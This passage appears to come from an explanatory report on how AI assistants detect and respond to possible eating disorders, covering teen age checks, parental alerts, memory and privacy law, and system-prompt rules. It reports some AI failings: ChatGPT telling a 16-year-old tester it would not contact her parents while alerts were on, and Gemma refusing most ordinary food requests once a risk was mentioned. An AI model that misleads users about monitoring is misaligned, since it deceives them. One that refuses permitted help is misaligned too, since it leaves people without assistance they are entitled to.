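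ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Across all the conditions, the share of replies containing at least one question, often a check on the user's safety, fell from nearly all to 13% for prompts that warranted a referral. Unless it asks, an assistant can't find out whether it is talking to Robin or to the healthy wrestler. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not be the cause.

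### Teenagers the system misses

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media objects that OpenAI has published no false-positive or false-negative rates for age prediction. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, he and Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, question whether the system identifies teenagers reliably.

Common Sense Media later tested whether ChatGPT would switch accounts to its teenage version. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never switched an account. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume that the teenage protections were on.

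The model might estimate a real teenager's age more accurately after months of use, because it looks at patterns over time. But OpenAI has incomplete information about a week-old account, and it had promised to treat users as under 18 in such cases. The problem is harder when a teenager uses ChatGPT without logging in, because there is no account history to judge and no linked parent to alert.

### Claude's minimum age

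Anyone who opens a Claude account must confirm that they are at least 18. In a post that Gizmodo dates to December 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers flag a conversation for review if the user mentions being younger, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It also said it was developing a classifier for subtler signs of youth. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* now states that the company disables accounts on "indicators of minor activity" and restores them if the user passes an age check. Yoti, an outside company, runs the check using a selfie, an identity document or its own app, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

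An adult mistaken for a minor stands to lose more with Anthropic than with ChatGPT, which keeps working in its teenage version. In *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision Apple users, a man describes a face check that repeatedly failed. He had 28 days to pass or lose his chats and stored memory. This is a single unverified report, and Anthropic also accepts identity documents.

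Exclusion also does little for a teenager who is already ill. Disabling Robin's account would prevent harmful advice from Claude, but it wouldn't tell anyone at home about the missed dinners, and Robin could ask another assistant. Users who learn that mentioning their age closes their account may stop mentioning it, which removes useful evidence.

Under the general account rules in Google's *Update your account to meet age requirements*, Google disables the account of a user it considers too young unless the user adds parental supervision or verifies a birthdate.

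### What a parent receives

ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts. Either can request the link, but the other has to accept, and a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check a conversation before OpenAI sends an alert about eating, looking for behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern". Robin's missed dinners might meet that description, but the wrestler's might too.

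The alert briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, includes information about support. It never includes the conversation, and linking doesn't let a parent read the teenager's chats. OpenAI advises parents to check on immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teenager contact a professional or someone they trust. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, which stops the alerts, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager ends it.

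Lauren Jonas, who heads OpenAI's youth and families division, told Engadget that full-time employees review everything the system flags, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. Golin doubted that OpenAI had enough staff for thorough reviews and asked how many conversations they check each day and how long they spend on each. Whether the one-hour aim is realistic depends on those numbers. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 flagged conversations a day would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 100,000 would require about 2,100.

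Human review can make alerts much more accurate. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 flags are correct, and reviewers pass on 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the incorrect ones. Parents would get 180 alerts, half of them correct, compared with one in ten if every flag went straight to a parent. These rates are hypothetical, and reviewers who see only text may find it hard to match them.

Even accurate alerts reach few families if few have linked their accounts. Golin says most parents don't use such controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. If one teenager in five had an account linked to a parent's and the system caught 80% of serious cases among them, it would alert parents in only 16% of all serious cases.

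### The dispute over missing alerts

In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicide and self-harm took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and sometimes never came. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders with ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, but they didn't go live until 10 September. Common Sense Media published new results on 6 October from two kinds of test.

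| Accounts linked to a parent | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new free accounts | Explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or eating, for up to an hour | None |
| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 prompts on many conditions over several weeks | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts on many conditions | Two, one of them about eating, both within an hour of testing on the topic |

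Two of the four personas in the short tests had eating disorders, and one described fainting and heart palpitations. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a teenager's disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions purging for the first time might not trigger an alert.

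OpenAI gave Common Sense Media a simpler explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It added this requirement to its help page only afterwards. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than required and others for longer, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many were in each group. The organisation stood by its findings, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI told WHYY that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice (*Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses 'unacceptable risk' to youth safety*).

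The delay can't explain the absence of alerts from accounts linked for more than three hours. The accounts that produced alerts had a long record of worrying prompts, but they had also been linked for weeks, so the results don't establish that the record mattered. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a day and then making one explicit disclosure.

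By either side's account, the absence of an alert in the first hours after linking doesn't show that a teenager is safe. The alerts that did arrive omitted the time of the conversation, so parents couldn't tell whether it had happened an hour or three days earlier.

### Whether to tell a parent

The main argument for alerts is that parents can help with treatment. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the creation of Tessa, told Engadget that she supports alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents gives parents an active role in restoring the child's weight. She added that fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever receiving treatment for it. Teenagers who don't think they are ill are unlikely to ask for help, so a parent may have to act first.

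An alert may also be the only way a parent finds out. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who asked chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody that they did so. But if these young people value the privacy, some may stop talking about food once they know that a parent could hear of it, or switch to an assistant that sends no alerts. The original assistant would then have no chance to give them a safer reply.

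On 17 September, ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact her parents, although parental alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed that and then faced a worried parent would have good reason to feel deceived.

Fitzsimmons-Craft's argument is also incomplete, because a therapist coaches the parents in the treatment she describes, while an alert may reach parents who know nothing about eating disorders. Some will get angry or police every meal. She accepts that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem, but still considers family involvement the best option available.

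An alert could endanger a teenager with a violent parent. One of Common Sense Media's test personas was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father, and one test message warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media still counted the absence of an alert as a failure. A teenager can refuse to link accounts with a parent, but a controlling parent may not accept a refusal, and ending the link later notifies the parent.

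One remedy would be to let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI already lets adult users choose a trusted contact, though only for concerns about suicide. Golin wants OpenAI to try alerts with a small group first and measure whether the teenagers do better, as well as whether the flags are accurate. The trial could record how many families reach a clinic after an alert, and how many teenagers unlink their accounts or stop mentioning food.

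## Memory across conversations and its privacy costs

Alerting Robin's parents, or even answering Robin's question about missed dinners more carefully, requires software that connects requests from five separate conversations. That software needs memory across conversations, so the developer has to keep information about Robin's eating for weeks. The developer also has to keep such information about many healthy users, because on day 6 it can't yet tell Robin apart from them.

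### Robin's requests with and without memory

Without memory, the assistant answers five ordinary requests separately. With the made-up figures from the additive classifier, the missed dinners alone would give about a 6% probability of an eating disorder, compared with the corrected 16% for all five requests together.

Memory can also clear up a suspicion. If a healthy school wrestler mentioned his weight class in September, a stored note would help explain his low goal weight in October.

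### Five ways to carry information over

Developers can keep nothing between conversations, keep everything, or choose something in between. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it stores | Who can read it | When it expires | What it would detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | Nothing beyond the ordinary chat history | The user, and the developer's staff if they have access | When the user or developer deletes the chat | Signs within one conversation, if the model notices them |
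| Flag for one conversation | A warning mark on the current thread | The model and the safety software | When the thread ends | A sign that the user later denies in the same thread |
| Short-lived safety note | A sentence or two about the concern | The model, the safety software and perhaps reviewers | After days or weeks | Robin's pattern, if the note outlasts the gaps between requests |
| Lasting risk profile | A score or label tied to the account, with the evidence for it | The developer's systems and staff, and courts that demand it | On deletion, or never | Robin's pattern, and slow changes over months or years |
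| Record on the user's device | Notes or scores on a phone or computer | The user, and anyone who can unlock the device | When the user deletes it | Robin's pattern, if Robin always uses that device |

A flag that lasts for one conversation would have helped in the test where Meta AI dropped the subject of vomiting once the tester blamed an upset stomach, but it would not help Robin, who makes only one request in each conversation.

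A safety note has to last long enough to be available in later conversations where it matters. If notes expired after seven days, the note from day 6 would still supply Robin's height on day 12. But the note about the new goal would expire on day 19, the day before Robin asked about dinner. Notes that lasted 30 days would cover the whole sequence.

Deciding when to write a note is harder, because Robin's height doesn't matter until day 12. The developer would have to write notes about ordinary requests, or let the software reread old chats once a later request looked worrying. Rereading avoids creating a new record about every dieter, but it works only while the old chats still exist.

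A lasting profile of a user could show a goal weight that falls slowly over a year. But a hacker or a curious employee would learn far more from it than from a note that expires.

Storing the record on the user's device keeps it away from the developer's staff. But the largest models run on the developer's servers, so the device would have to send the record with each question, or run a small classifier and send only a warning. Robin might gain little privacy, since a parent may know the phone's passcode. Robin could also erase the record or avoid it by using a school computer.

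CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes a related system that OpenAI is testing with some business customers. It looks for risks across several interactions and sends OpenAI a signal about the type of activity. The system is meant to let OpenAI keep its promise not to retain those customers' data.

### What the developers keep

OpenAI has built something close to the short-lived note. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety work writes "safety summaries", brief factual notes on earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber security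 as possible extensions, but not eating disorders, so ChatGPT would probably not write a summary about Robin.

OpenAI tested the summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative improvements, 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to 28%. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

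OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, in which they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a small slip, or that about one in six was badly wrong, which would be much worse for the users concerned.

Users can't opt out of this system by turning off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same of temporary chats, which otherwise stay out of a user's history. OpenAI explains how to view, correct and delete ordinary memories, but describes no such controls for safety summaries.

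Under Anthropic's current rules, Claude's ordinary memory no longer saves health or other sensitive topics unless the user switches this on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates these rules to 25 August. Users who switch it on see a notice each time Claude saves such a detail, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of a sensitive topic.

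If Robin were an adult using Claude with the default settings, Claude might save Robin's interest in balanced lunches and school timetable. It would probably leave out Robin's BMI and goal weight, which a detector needs most. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats, but Robin would have no reason to.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a chat for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, if its automated systems flag the chat as breaking its usage policy. These records are about policy violations rather than illness, and Anthropic doesn't say that Claude consults them in later conversations. But a request for help hiding an eating disorder could plausibly trigger a flag, in which case a score from when a user was 18 could still exist when she is 25.

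Google is more permissive, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when memory is on. Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Even so, Gemini might not use what it remembers to raise a concern. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes a feature that draws on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google services. He says Gemini tries not to make assumptions about health unprompted, though it will discuss health if asked. Bringing up Robin's old BMI result might count as such an assumption.

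Meta's assistant has saved personal details from chats since early 2025, for instance that a user is vegan. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would also use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not at first in the EU or the UK. It said it would not use conversations about health to choose advertisements. If Meta treats a request for a diet plan as an interest in dieting rather than as a conversation about health, someone with an eating disorder could see diet advertisements because of it.

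### When an inference becomes health data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. Robin never mentions an illness, so a developer might argue that the body weights, lunch request and timetable it holds are not health data.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in case C-184/20 on 1 August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that Article 9 also protects information from which a sensitive fact can be deduced.

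The Court applied similar reasoning to health in October 2024, in case C-21/23. It held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A father who asks an assistant about his daughter's missed meals creates the same uncertainty about whom the data describes. The rulings do not specify how likely an inference must be for data to count as sensitive. A label of "possible eating disorder" based on a 16% probability will usually be wrong, but it is still a statement about Robin's health.

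Explicit consent seems the most realistic of Article 9's exceptions for a private developer. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't consent, and the one for medical care depends on professionals with a duty of secrecy. A country could also pass a law that allows the processing in the public interest. Google cites consent as its legal basis for Gemini's memory but "legitimate interests" for keeping the service safe. Legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary data, but they are not among Article 9's exceptions.

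If a service relies on a child's consent, a parent must authorise it when the child is under 16. Some countries have set a lower age limit, which can be as low as 13. Below the limit, Robin could not agree to monitoring without a parent knowing.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Leaving calorie counts out of a reply probably isn't serious enough, but closing an account or alerting a parent might be. Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid the article. In a 2023 case about credit scores, C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A court might take the same view of an eating-disorder score if reviewers approved almost every flag.

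Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, is more explicit about inferences. Its definition of health data covers anything about a person's health that a company infers from other information, including with machine learning. Without consent, a company may collect only the health data it needs to provide something the consumer requested. Consumers can demand deletion, even from backups, and can sue. A developer could argue that safe advice is part of the service Robin requested, but Robin could answer that a meal plan doesn't require a hidden note about an eating disorder.

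### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Legal doubts like these have already kept one safety system out of the EU. In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos in which someone might be suicidal, based partly on friends' comments such as "Are you ok?" The software passed them to reviewers, who could show the user sources of help or contact emergency services. Facebook said in November that the system had led to more than 100 checks by emergency services in a month. It announced that it would extend the system to most of the world but not to the EU, where the GDPR was about to take effect.

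In 2020, the company introduced a reduced version in Europe. It could hide or remove posts about suicide and self-harm to protect other people from distressing content, but it did not send them to reviewers who might contact emergency services to help the person who wrote them.

Facebook's decision shows that a company may withhold a safety feature because of legal uncertainty alone. No court had ruled on the system, so the decision does not prove that EU law forbids such detection. An eating-disorder detector could face stronger objections, because it would combine ordinary requests over weeks, whereas Facebook looked for immediate danger in a post or video. Developers also differ over how far to intervene. In September 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*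 (2025).

### Labels that outlast an illness

Old data can harm people who are trying to recover. For *The distressing ads that persist* (2022), Gak, Olojo and Salehi interviewed people with histories of dieting and disordered eating about the weight-loss advertisements that platforms targeted at them. According to the summary in *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), the advertisements worsened anxiety about food and exercise and damaged self-esteem. Gak and colleagues partly blame persistent personal data and crude methods of deciding what is relevant to someone. Their interviews can't show how common the harm is.

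An assistant's memory could have a similar effect even without advertising. OpenAI says, for example, that remembering dietary preferences can improve a restaurant search. If ChatGPT had saved Robin's goal weight, it might still favour light meals two years later, when Robin was in recovery and needed to eat more. Woodward acknowledges that Gemini can struggle with changes in a user's life, such as a divorce.

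A stale risk label causes the opposite problem. A recovered user who now studies nutrition might keep getting replies without the figures she needs for her coursework. The labels also become less accurate as people recover. Suppose 46% of users have an eating disorder when flagged, as in the earlier calculation with 99% specificity, and a third of those recover over the next few years. If the developer never removes labels, only about 31% of them will still be correct, ignoring new cases.

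Letting users correct old data may not be enough. *Why am I Still Seeing This* randomly assigned Facebook users to choose "See less" for advertisements about either weight control or parenting. The setting did not significantly reduce the number of those advertisements they saw. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes later references less likely but doesn't delete the source. An expiry date on stored data protects users without requiring them to revisit an old illness in a settings menu.

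### Whether monitoring discourages disclosure

People may write less openly if they know that a developer looks for signs of illness. The best evidence for this comes from other settings. In a randomised trial by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), American adolescents listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. About 47% of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of it.

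In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person did. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches outside the United States for personally sensitive terms fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance.

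None of these studies involved eating disorders or current AI assistants, so they can't show how much Robin would hold back. They do suggest that users would hold back less over a note only the model can see than over review by the developer's staff. Hiding the monitoring might prevent this for a while, but users who discovered it could lose trust in every setting the developer offers.

### Deletion, legal demands and consent

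Deleting a conversation doesn't always delete all the data the developer keeps from it. In ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user may have to delete each separately. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, though it disconnects the chat from the user's account.

Private modes shorten the retention period but don't eliminate it. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours.

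Courts can override these limits. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception for legal obligations. *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes a 2025 court order that required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. The order came from a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and had nothing to do with users' health. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

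A lawyer might also want one person's record, for example to argue in a custody dispute that a parent is ill. Evidence of illness would be much easier to find in a risk profile than in thousands of raw messages. A developer can't hand over a note that has expired and been deleted, but a court could order it to stop deleting notes before then.

Requiring consent would address many of the privacy objections, but it would exclude many of the people a detector is meant to find. People who don't think they are ill have little reason to agree to monitoring, and those hiding an illness have a reason to refuse. An opt-in record would mainly suit people in recovery who want help noticing a relapse, such as WellnessBot's participants, who listed their own warning signs. Automatic monitoring would reach more people whose illness nobody has noticed, but it would also store mistaken inferences about many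 healthy users.

If the assistant would use its memory only to reply more gently, a short note that expires after about a month seems a better compromise than a lasting profile. The note could cover all five of Robin's requests, and it would limit outdated labels and exposure to legal demands. OpenAI's tests on self-harm suggest that such notes can improve replies, but don't show that they would work for eating disorders, where the early signs are more ordinary. The legal basis for keeping these notes would also remain a problem in the EU.

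Users should be able to read the note and correct it, even though Robin might stop mentioning food after seeing it. The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so a developer in the EU couldn't count on keeping the note secret.

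## What to say and do once risk is suspected

A safety note about Robin is worth keeping only if it leads to a better reply. The assistant has several options between answering as usual and refusing, and the right one depends on how likely an eating disorder is and how much physical danger the user may be in.

### Six possible responses

The table lists six responses from least to most intrusive. The matching is a judgement about costs and benefits rather than a tested protocol.

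| Response | Strength of suspicion | Medical danger | Cost if the user is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without numbers | Slight | None apparent | A less precise answer |
| Ask an open question | Slight to moderate | None apparent | One extra message |
| Name the concern | Moderate | Possible, such as continuing weight loss | The user may feel accused |
| Withhold a specific plan | Moderate, or any level if the plan itself is unsafe | The plan could cause harm | The user has to look elsewhere |
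| Offer a helpline or clinician | Strong, or the user discloses an illness | Lasting symptoms, such as dizziness | Advice the user doesn't need |
| Urge emergency care | None needed | Symptoms that may be life-threatening | Possibly an unnecessary trip to hospital |

The assistant can combine these responses, and it can skip the milder ones when the danger is serious. It can also relax a precaution. For example, if it gives an office worker a week of dinners without calorie counts and the worker then asks for the counts, it can add them, provided nothing else suggests risk.

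A user can't answer an open question with just "yes" or "no". "What are you hoping to get from the new goal?" gives the wrestler a chance to mention his weight class. Many people who are ill would answer "no" to "Do you have an eating disorder?" A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does next. Otherwise it just prolongs the conversation, which Common Sense Media criticised.

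Naming the concern needs stronger evidence because it is harder to take back. If naming it does nine times as much good when the person has an eating disorder as harm when they don't, the earlier rule for choosing thresholds requires a probability above 10%. Robin's corrected probability of 16% is above that hypothetical threshold.

Whether to withhold a diet plan depends more on the plan than on the user. A diet aimed at a weight below the healthy range has no obvious health benefit even for someone without an eating disorder, so the assistant can decline to write it without deciding whether the user is ill.

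### Symptoms that need urgent care

An eating disorder can disturb the salts in the blood, and this can cause a dangerous heart rhythm with little warning. Someone who may have an eating disorder needs emergency care for any of these symptoms:

- fainting or collapsing;
- chest pain, trouble breathing, or a heartbeat that is irregular, pounding or unusually slow;
- confusion, a seizure or sudden severe weakness;
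- vomiting blood, or being unable to keep fluids down.

Someone who intends to act on suicidal thoughts also needs immediate help.

The assistant doesn't need to estimate the probability of an eating disorder before it responds to these symptoms, because a dieter without an eating disorder should also get help for chest pain. The assistant also shouldn't treat a normal BMI as reassuring. Milder symptoms, such as often feeling cold or dizzy, are a reason to see a doctor within days, or sooner if they get worse.

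A severely undernourished person can also become dangerously ill by suddenly eating much more, because this can further upset the salts in their blood. An assistant that offers a generous meal plan to someone who says they are nearly starving could therefore harm them. Such a person needs medical supervision while they start eating again.

### Numbers, praise and appearance

Eating-disorder experts advise against drawing attention to numbers. A reply can still be useful without them, since suggesting dishes and ordinary portions gives someone enough information to make dinner.

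Praise for weight loss can reward the illness, as some of WellnessBot's replies may have done. Praise may not be safe for a heavier user either, because fast weight loss can be a warning sign at any size. The assistant could instead ask how the person has been feeling, though a man who has lost weight on his doctor's advice may be disappointed that it doesn't congratulate him.

Even kind comments on appearance have a similar problem. Someone with anorexia may take "you look healthy" to mean that she has gained weight. General praise can also go wrong. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. An assistant would do better to respond to her distress without commenting on her looks.

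### What Anthropic tells Claude

In *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic publishes the core system prompts it uses in its Claude apps. Under the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt dated 16 April, if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" about nutrition, diet or exercise. The ban covers numbers meant to set healthier goals or warn of danger, so it would rule out the BMI calculations that Anthropic's reviewers saw in Opus 5.

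Once signs appear, the rule applies "anywhere else in the conversation". If a user mentions purging and asks for a running plan 20 turns later, Claude should still leave out the distances. The same rule is in the most recent prompt for Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates to 9 November.

The rule doesn't address later conversations, so for Robin, who starts a new one each time, a warning sign on day 12 needn't affect the reply on day 20. It also doesn't define the signs or specify what could lift the restriction. If Claude mistook the wrestler's goal for disordered eating, the wrestler might not get a training plan with numbers even after explaining. Claude could still help a person in recovery shop and cook, but the rule doesn't make clear whether it could help her measure the portions her dietitian prescribed.

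Anthropic's published prompts also don't show everything the model receives. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from its published prompt. According to the model's reply, it also received unpublished blocks for features such as memory and searching past chats. Those blocks might extend the eating rule to new conversations, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic says its updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so the developer of a diet app built on Claude has to write their own rule.

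According to Willison, earlier prompts did not mention disordered eating by name. Anthropic has since added to the rule for some models. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells Claude not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed or to invent psychological reasons for someone's restricting, bingeing or purging. Claude may repeat what the user has said and ask what connections the user sees, but it shouldn't suggest, for example, that a difficult relationship caused the illness.

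The ban on naming a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed makes sense for software that is often wrong. At a 16% probability, about five in six users like Robin would not have an eating disorder. But someone who never hears the words "eating disorder" may not look for the right help. The same prompt tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, which comes close to naming the illness. A middle course is to describe the behaviour and its danger, and leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

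The prompts also differ on safety-assessment questions. Opus 5's includes an instruction not to ask them when it suspects a mental-health crisis, but to express concern and offer support. Fable 5.1's has no such instruction. This matters for physical danger, because an assistant that avoids asking about fainting may never learn of it. It can still tell the user which symptoms need emergency care without asking anything.

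Both prompts instruct Claude to raise its concerns kindly without "recounting or auditing the conversation". A user who is shown a list of her own worrying messages may feel watched and start defending each one instead of talking about how she is.

### OpenAI's rules for adults

It is unclear whether OpenAI gives ChatGPT an equally specific rule for adults. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says models should follow instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as is safe. It lists asking for self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful request and describes such cases as a conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. A request for a strict diet creates the same conflict, but the general principle doesn't settle whether an adult who may be ill should get calorie counts.

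OpenAI's principles for younger users include extra care over body image and disordered eating. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says these principles apply to ages 13 to 17. They would not cover an 18-year-old with the same symptoms as a 17-year-old, although about half of eating disorders begin after 18.

OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI says this led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. None of the categories it scored at the time covered eating disorders, so those figures don't measure how ChatGPT responds to adults who have them.

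### A reply to Robin

On day 20, Robin asks for a way to explain missed dinners to a parent. Suppose the assistant has a safety note about the earlier requests. It might reply:

> I can help you talk to your parent, and it'll probably go best if you give them the real reason. What's been getting in the way of dinner? If it's practice or homework, we can write a message asking them to save you a plate. If you've been skipping dinner to lose weight, that can make you ill even if you feel fine now, so it's important to tell someone. You could start with "I've been missing dinner and I want to talk about why." If home isn't a safe place to start, you could talk to a school nurse, a doctor or another adult you trust.

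The reply begins by offering to help with the real reason because Robin may want to be honest. Someone who asks how to explain missed dinners hasn't necessarily asked for a lie. The offer lets the assistant avoid writing a cover story without accusing Robin of wanting one.

The single question is open-ended, so a wrestler who trains at dinner time can explain that and get a useful message to send to his parent. A message that helps him get a meal is better than one that only excuses him for missing it. If he is skipping dinner to make his weight class, the warning applies to him too.

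The sentence about losing weight names a behaviour rather than an illness. It starts with "if" because the assistant doesn't know why Robin misses dinner. It draws on the goal weight from day 12 without mentioning it, and it doesn't require Robin to agree that anything is wrong.

A parent or nurse can see whether Robin looks unwell, but the assistant can't. The reply also suggests other adults because some teenagers aren't safe telling a parent. Unlike an automatic alert, the reply leaves the decision to Robin.

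The reply doesn't mention calories, BMI or Robin's body, and it leaves out emergency advice because Robin hasn't described any symptoms. If Robin had reported fainting, the reply should have started with that and left the conversation with the parent for later. A helpline number would be reasonable, but a nurse or doctor can take Robin's pulse and arrange a blood test, so the assistant could offer the number once Robin says more.

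Without memory, the assistant would know only about the missed dinners. The made-up probability would be about 6%, enough for a careful reply but below the 10% threshold for naming the concern. The assistant could leave out the sentence about weight and keep the rest. Memory therefore matters less for replying well to this request than for calculating Robin's risk. It would have mattered more on day 12, when the assistant needed Robin's height to see that the goal was too low.

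Robin might answer, "I'm just not hungry." The assistant shouldn't argue, but it also shouldn't drop the subject the way Meta AI did with one tester. It could accept the answer, suggest seeing a doctor if the poor appetite continues, and keep numbers out of later replies about food.

### What blocking did on social media

Refusing every request about food from anyone who might be ill may carry risks, although it would spare developers these judgements and avoid giving harmful advice. Social media companies have tried something similar, and Winecoff and Klyman summarise two studies that suggest it can backfire.

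Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that after Instagram restricted searches for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users changed the spellings so they could still find the posts. The variations grew more complex over time, and people who used them participated more and endorsed the harmful material more strongly.

The study shows that users easily evaded a ban on particular words. It is weaker evidence that the ban made anyone worse, because the users who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed. Others may have given up after a failed search and benefited.

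Feuston and colleagues (2020) describe how platforms harmed people by removing posts meant as support or self-reflection, including posts about recovery. The people affected said they felt erased and lost some of their sense of community and autonomy, which could make recovery harder. Their accounts can't show how many people moderation harmed or protected.

An assistant differs from Instagram in ways that affect both findings. Refusing a request doesn't take anything away from a community, because the request isn't a public post. An assistant can also interpret a misspelled word, but users can still give a false reason for a request, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers did.

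Tests of assistants have produced a result much like Feuston's. Gemma refused most ordinary food requests when the context was risky, for instance because the user had disclosed an eating disorder. Someone in recovery who mentions her diagnosis when asking for breakfast ideas might therefore be refused. She may leave the diagnosis out next time, and the assistant would then lack its best evidence of risk and might give her the calorie counts that the refusal was meant to withhold.

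The assistant can avoid much of this with a narrower refusal, such as declining to set a calorie target but still suggesting breakfast. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is the company's own claim about requests in general, but it suggests that developers can sometimes make a model safer and reduce unnecessary refusals at the same time.

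### Trials of supportive chatbots

Some researchers have built chatbots to help people as well as avoid harming them. Gemma Sharp's team at Monash University developed the Eating Disorder Electronic Single-Session Intervention (ED ESSI), a chatbot that gives people one 30-minute session while they wait for treatment. It includes videos of people with lived experience and passes what the patient discusses to their clinician. InsideOut Institute's *'It gave me hope'* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 60 patients on waiting lists around Australia used the chatbot.

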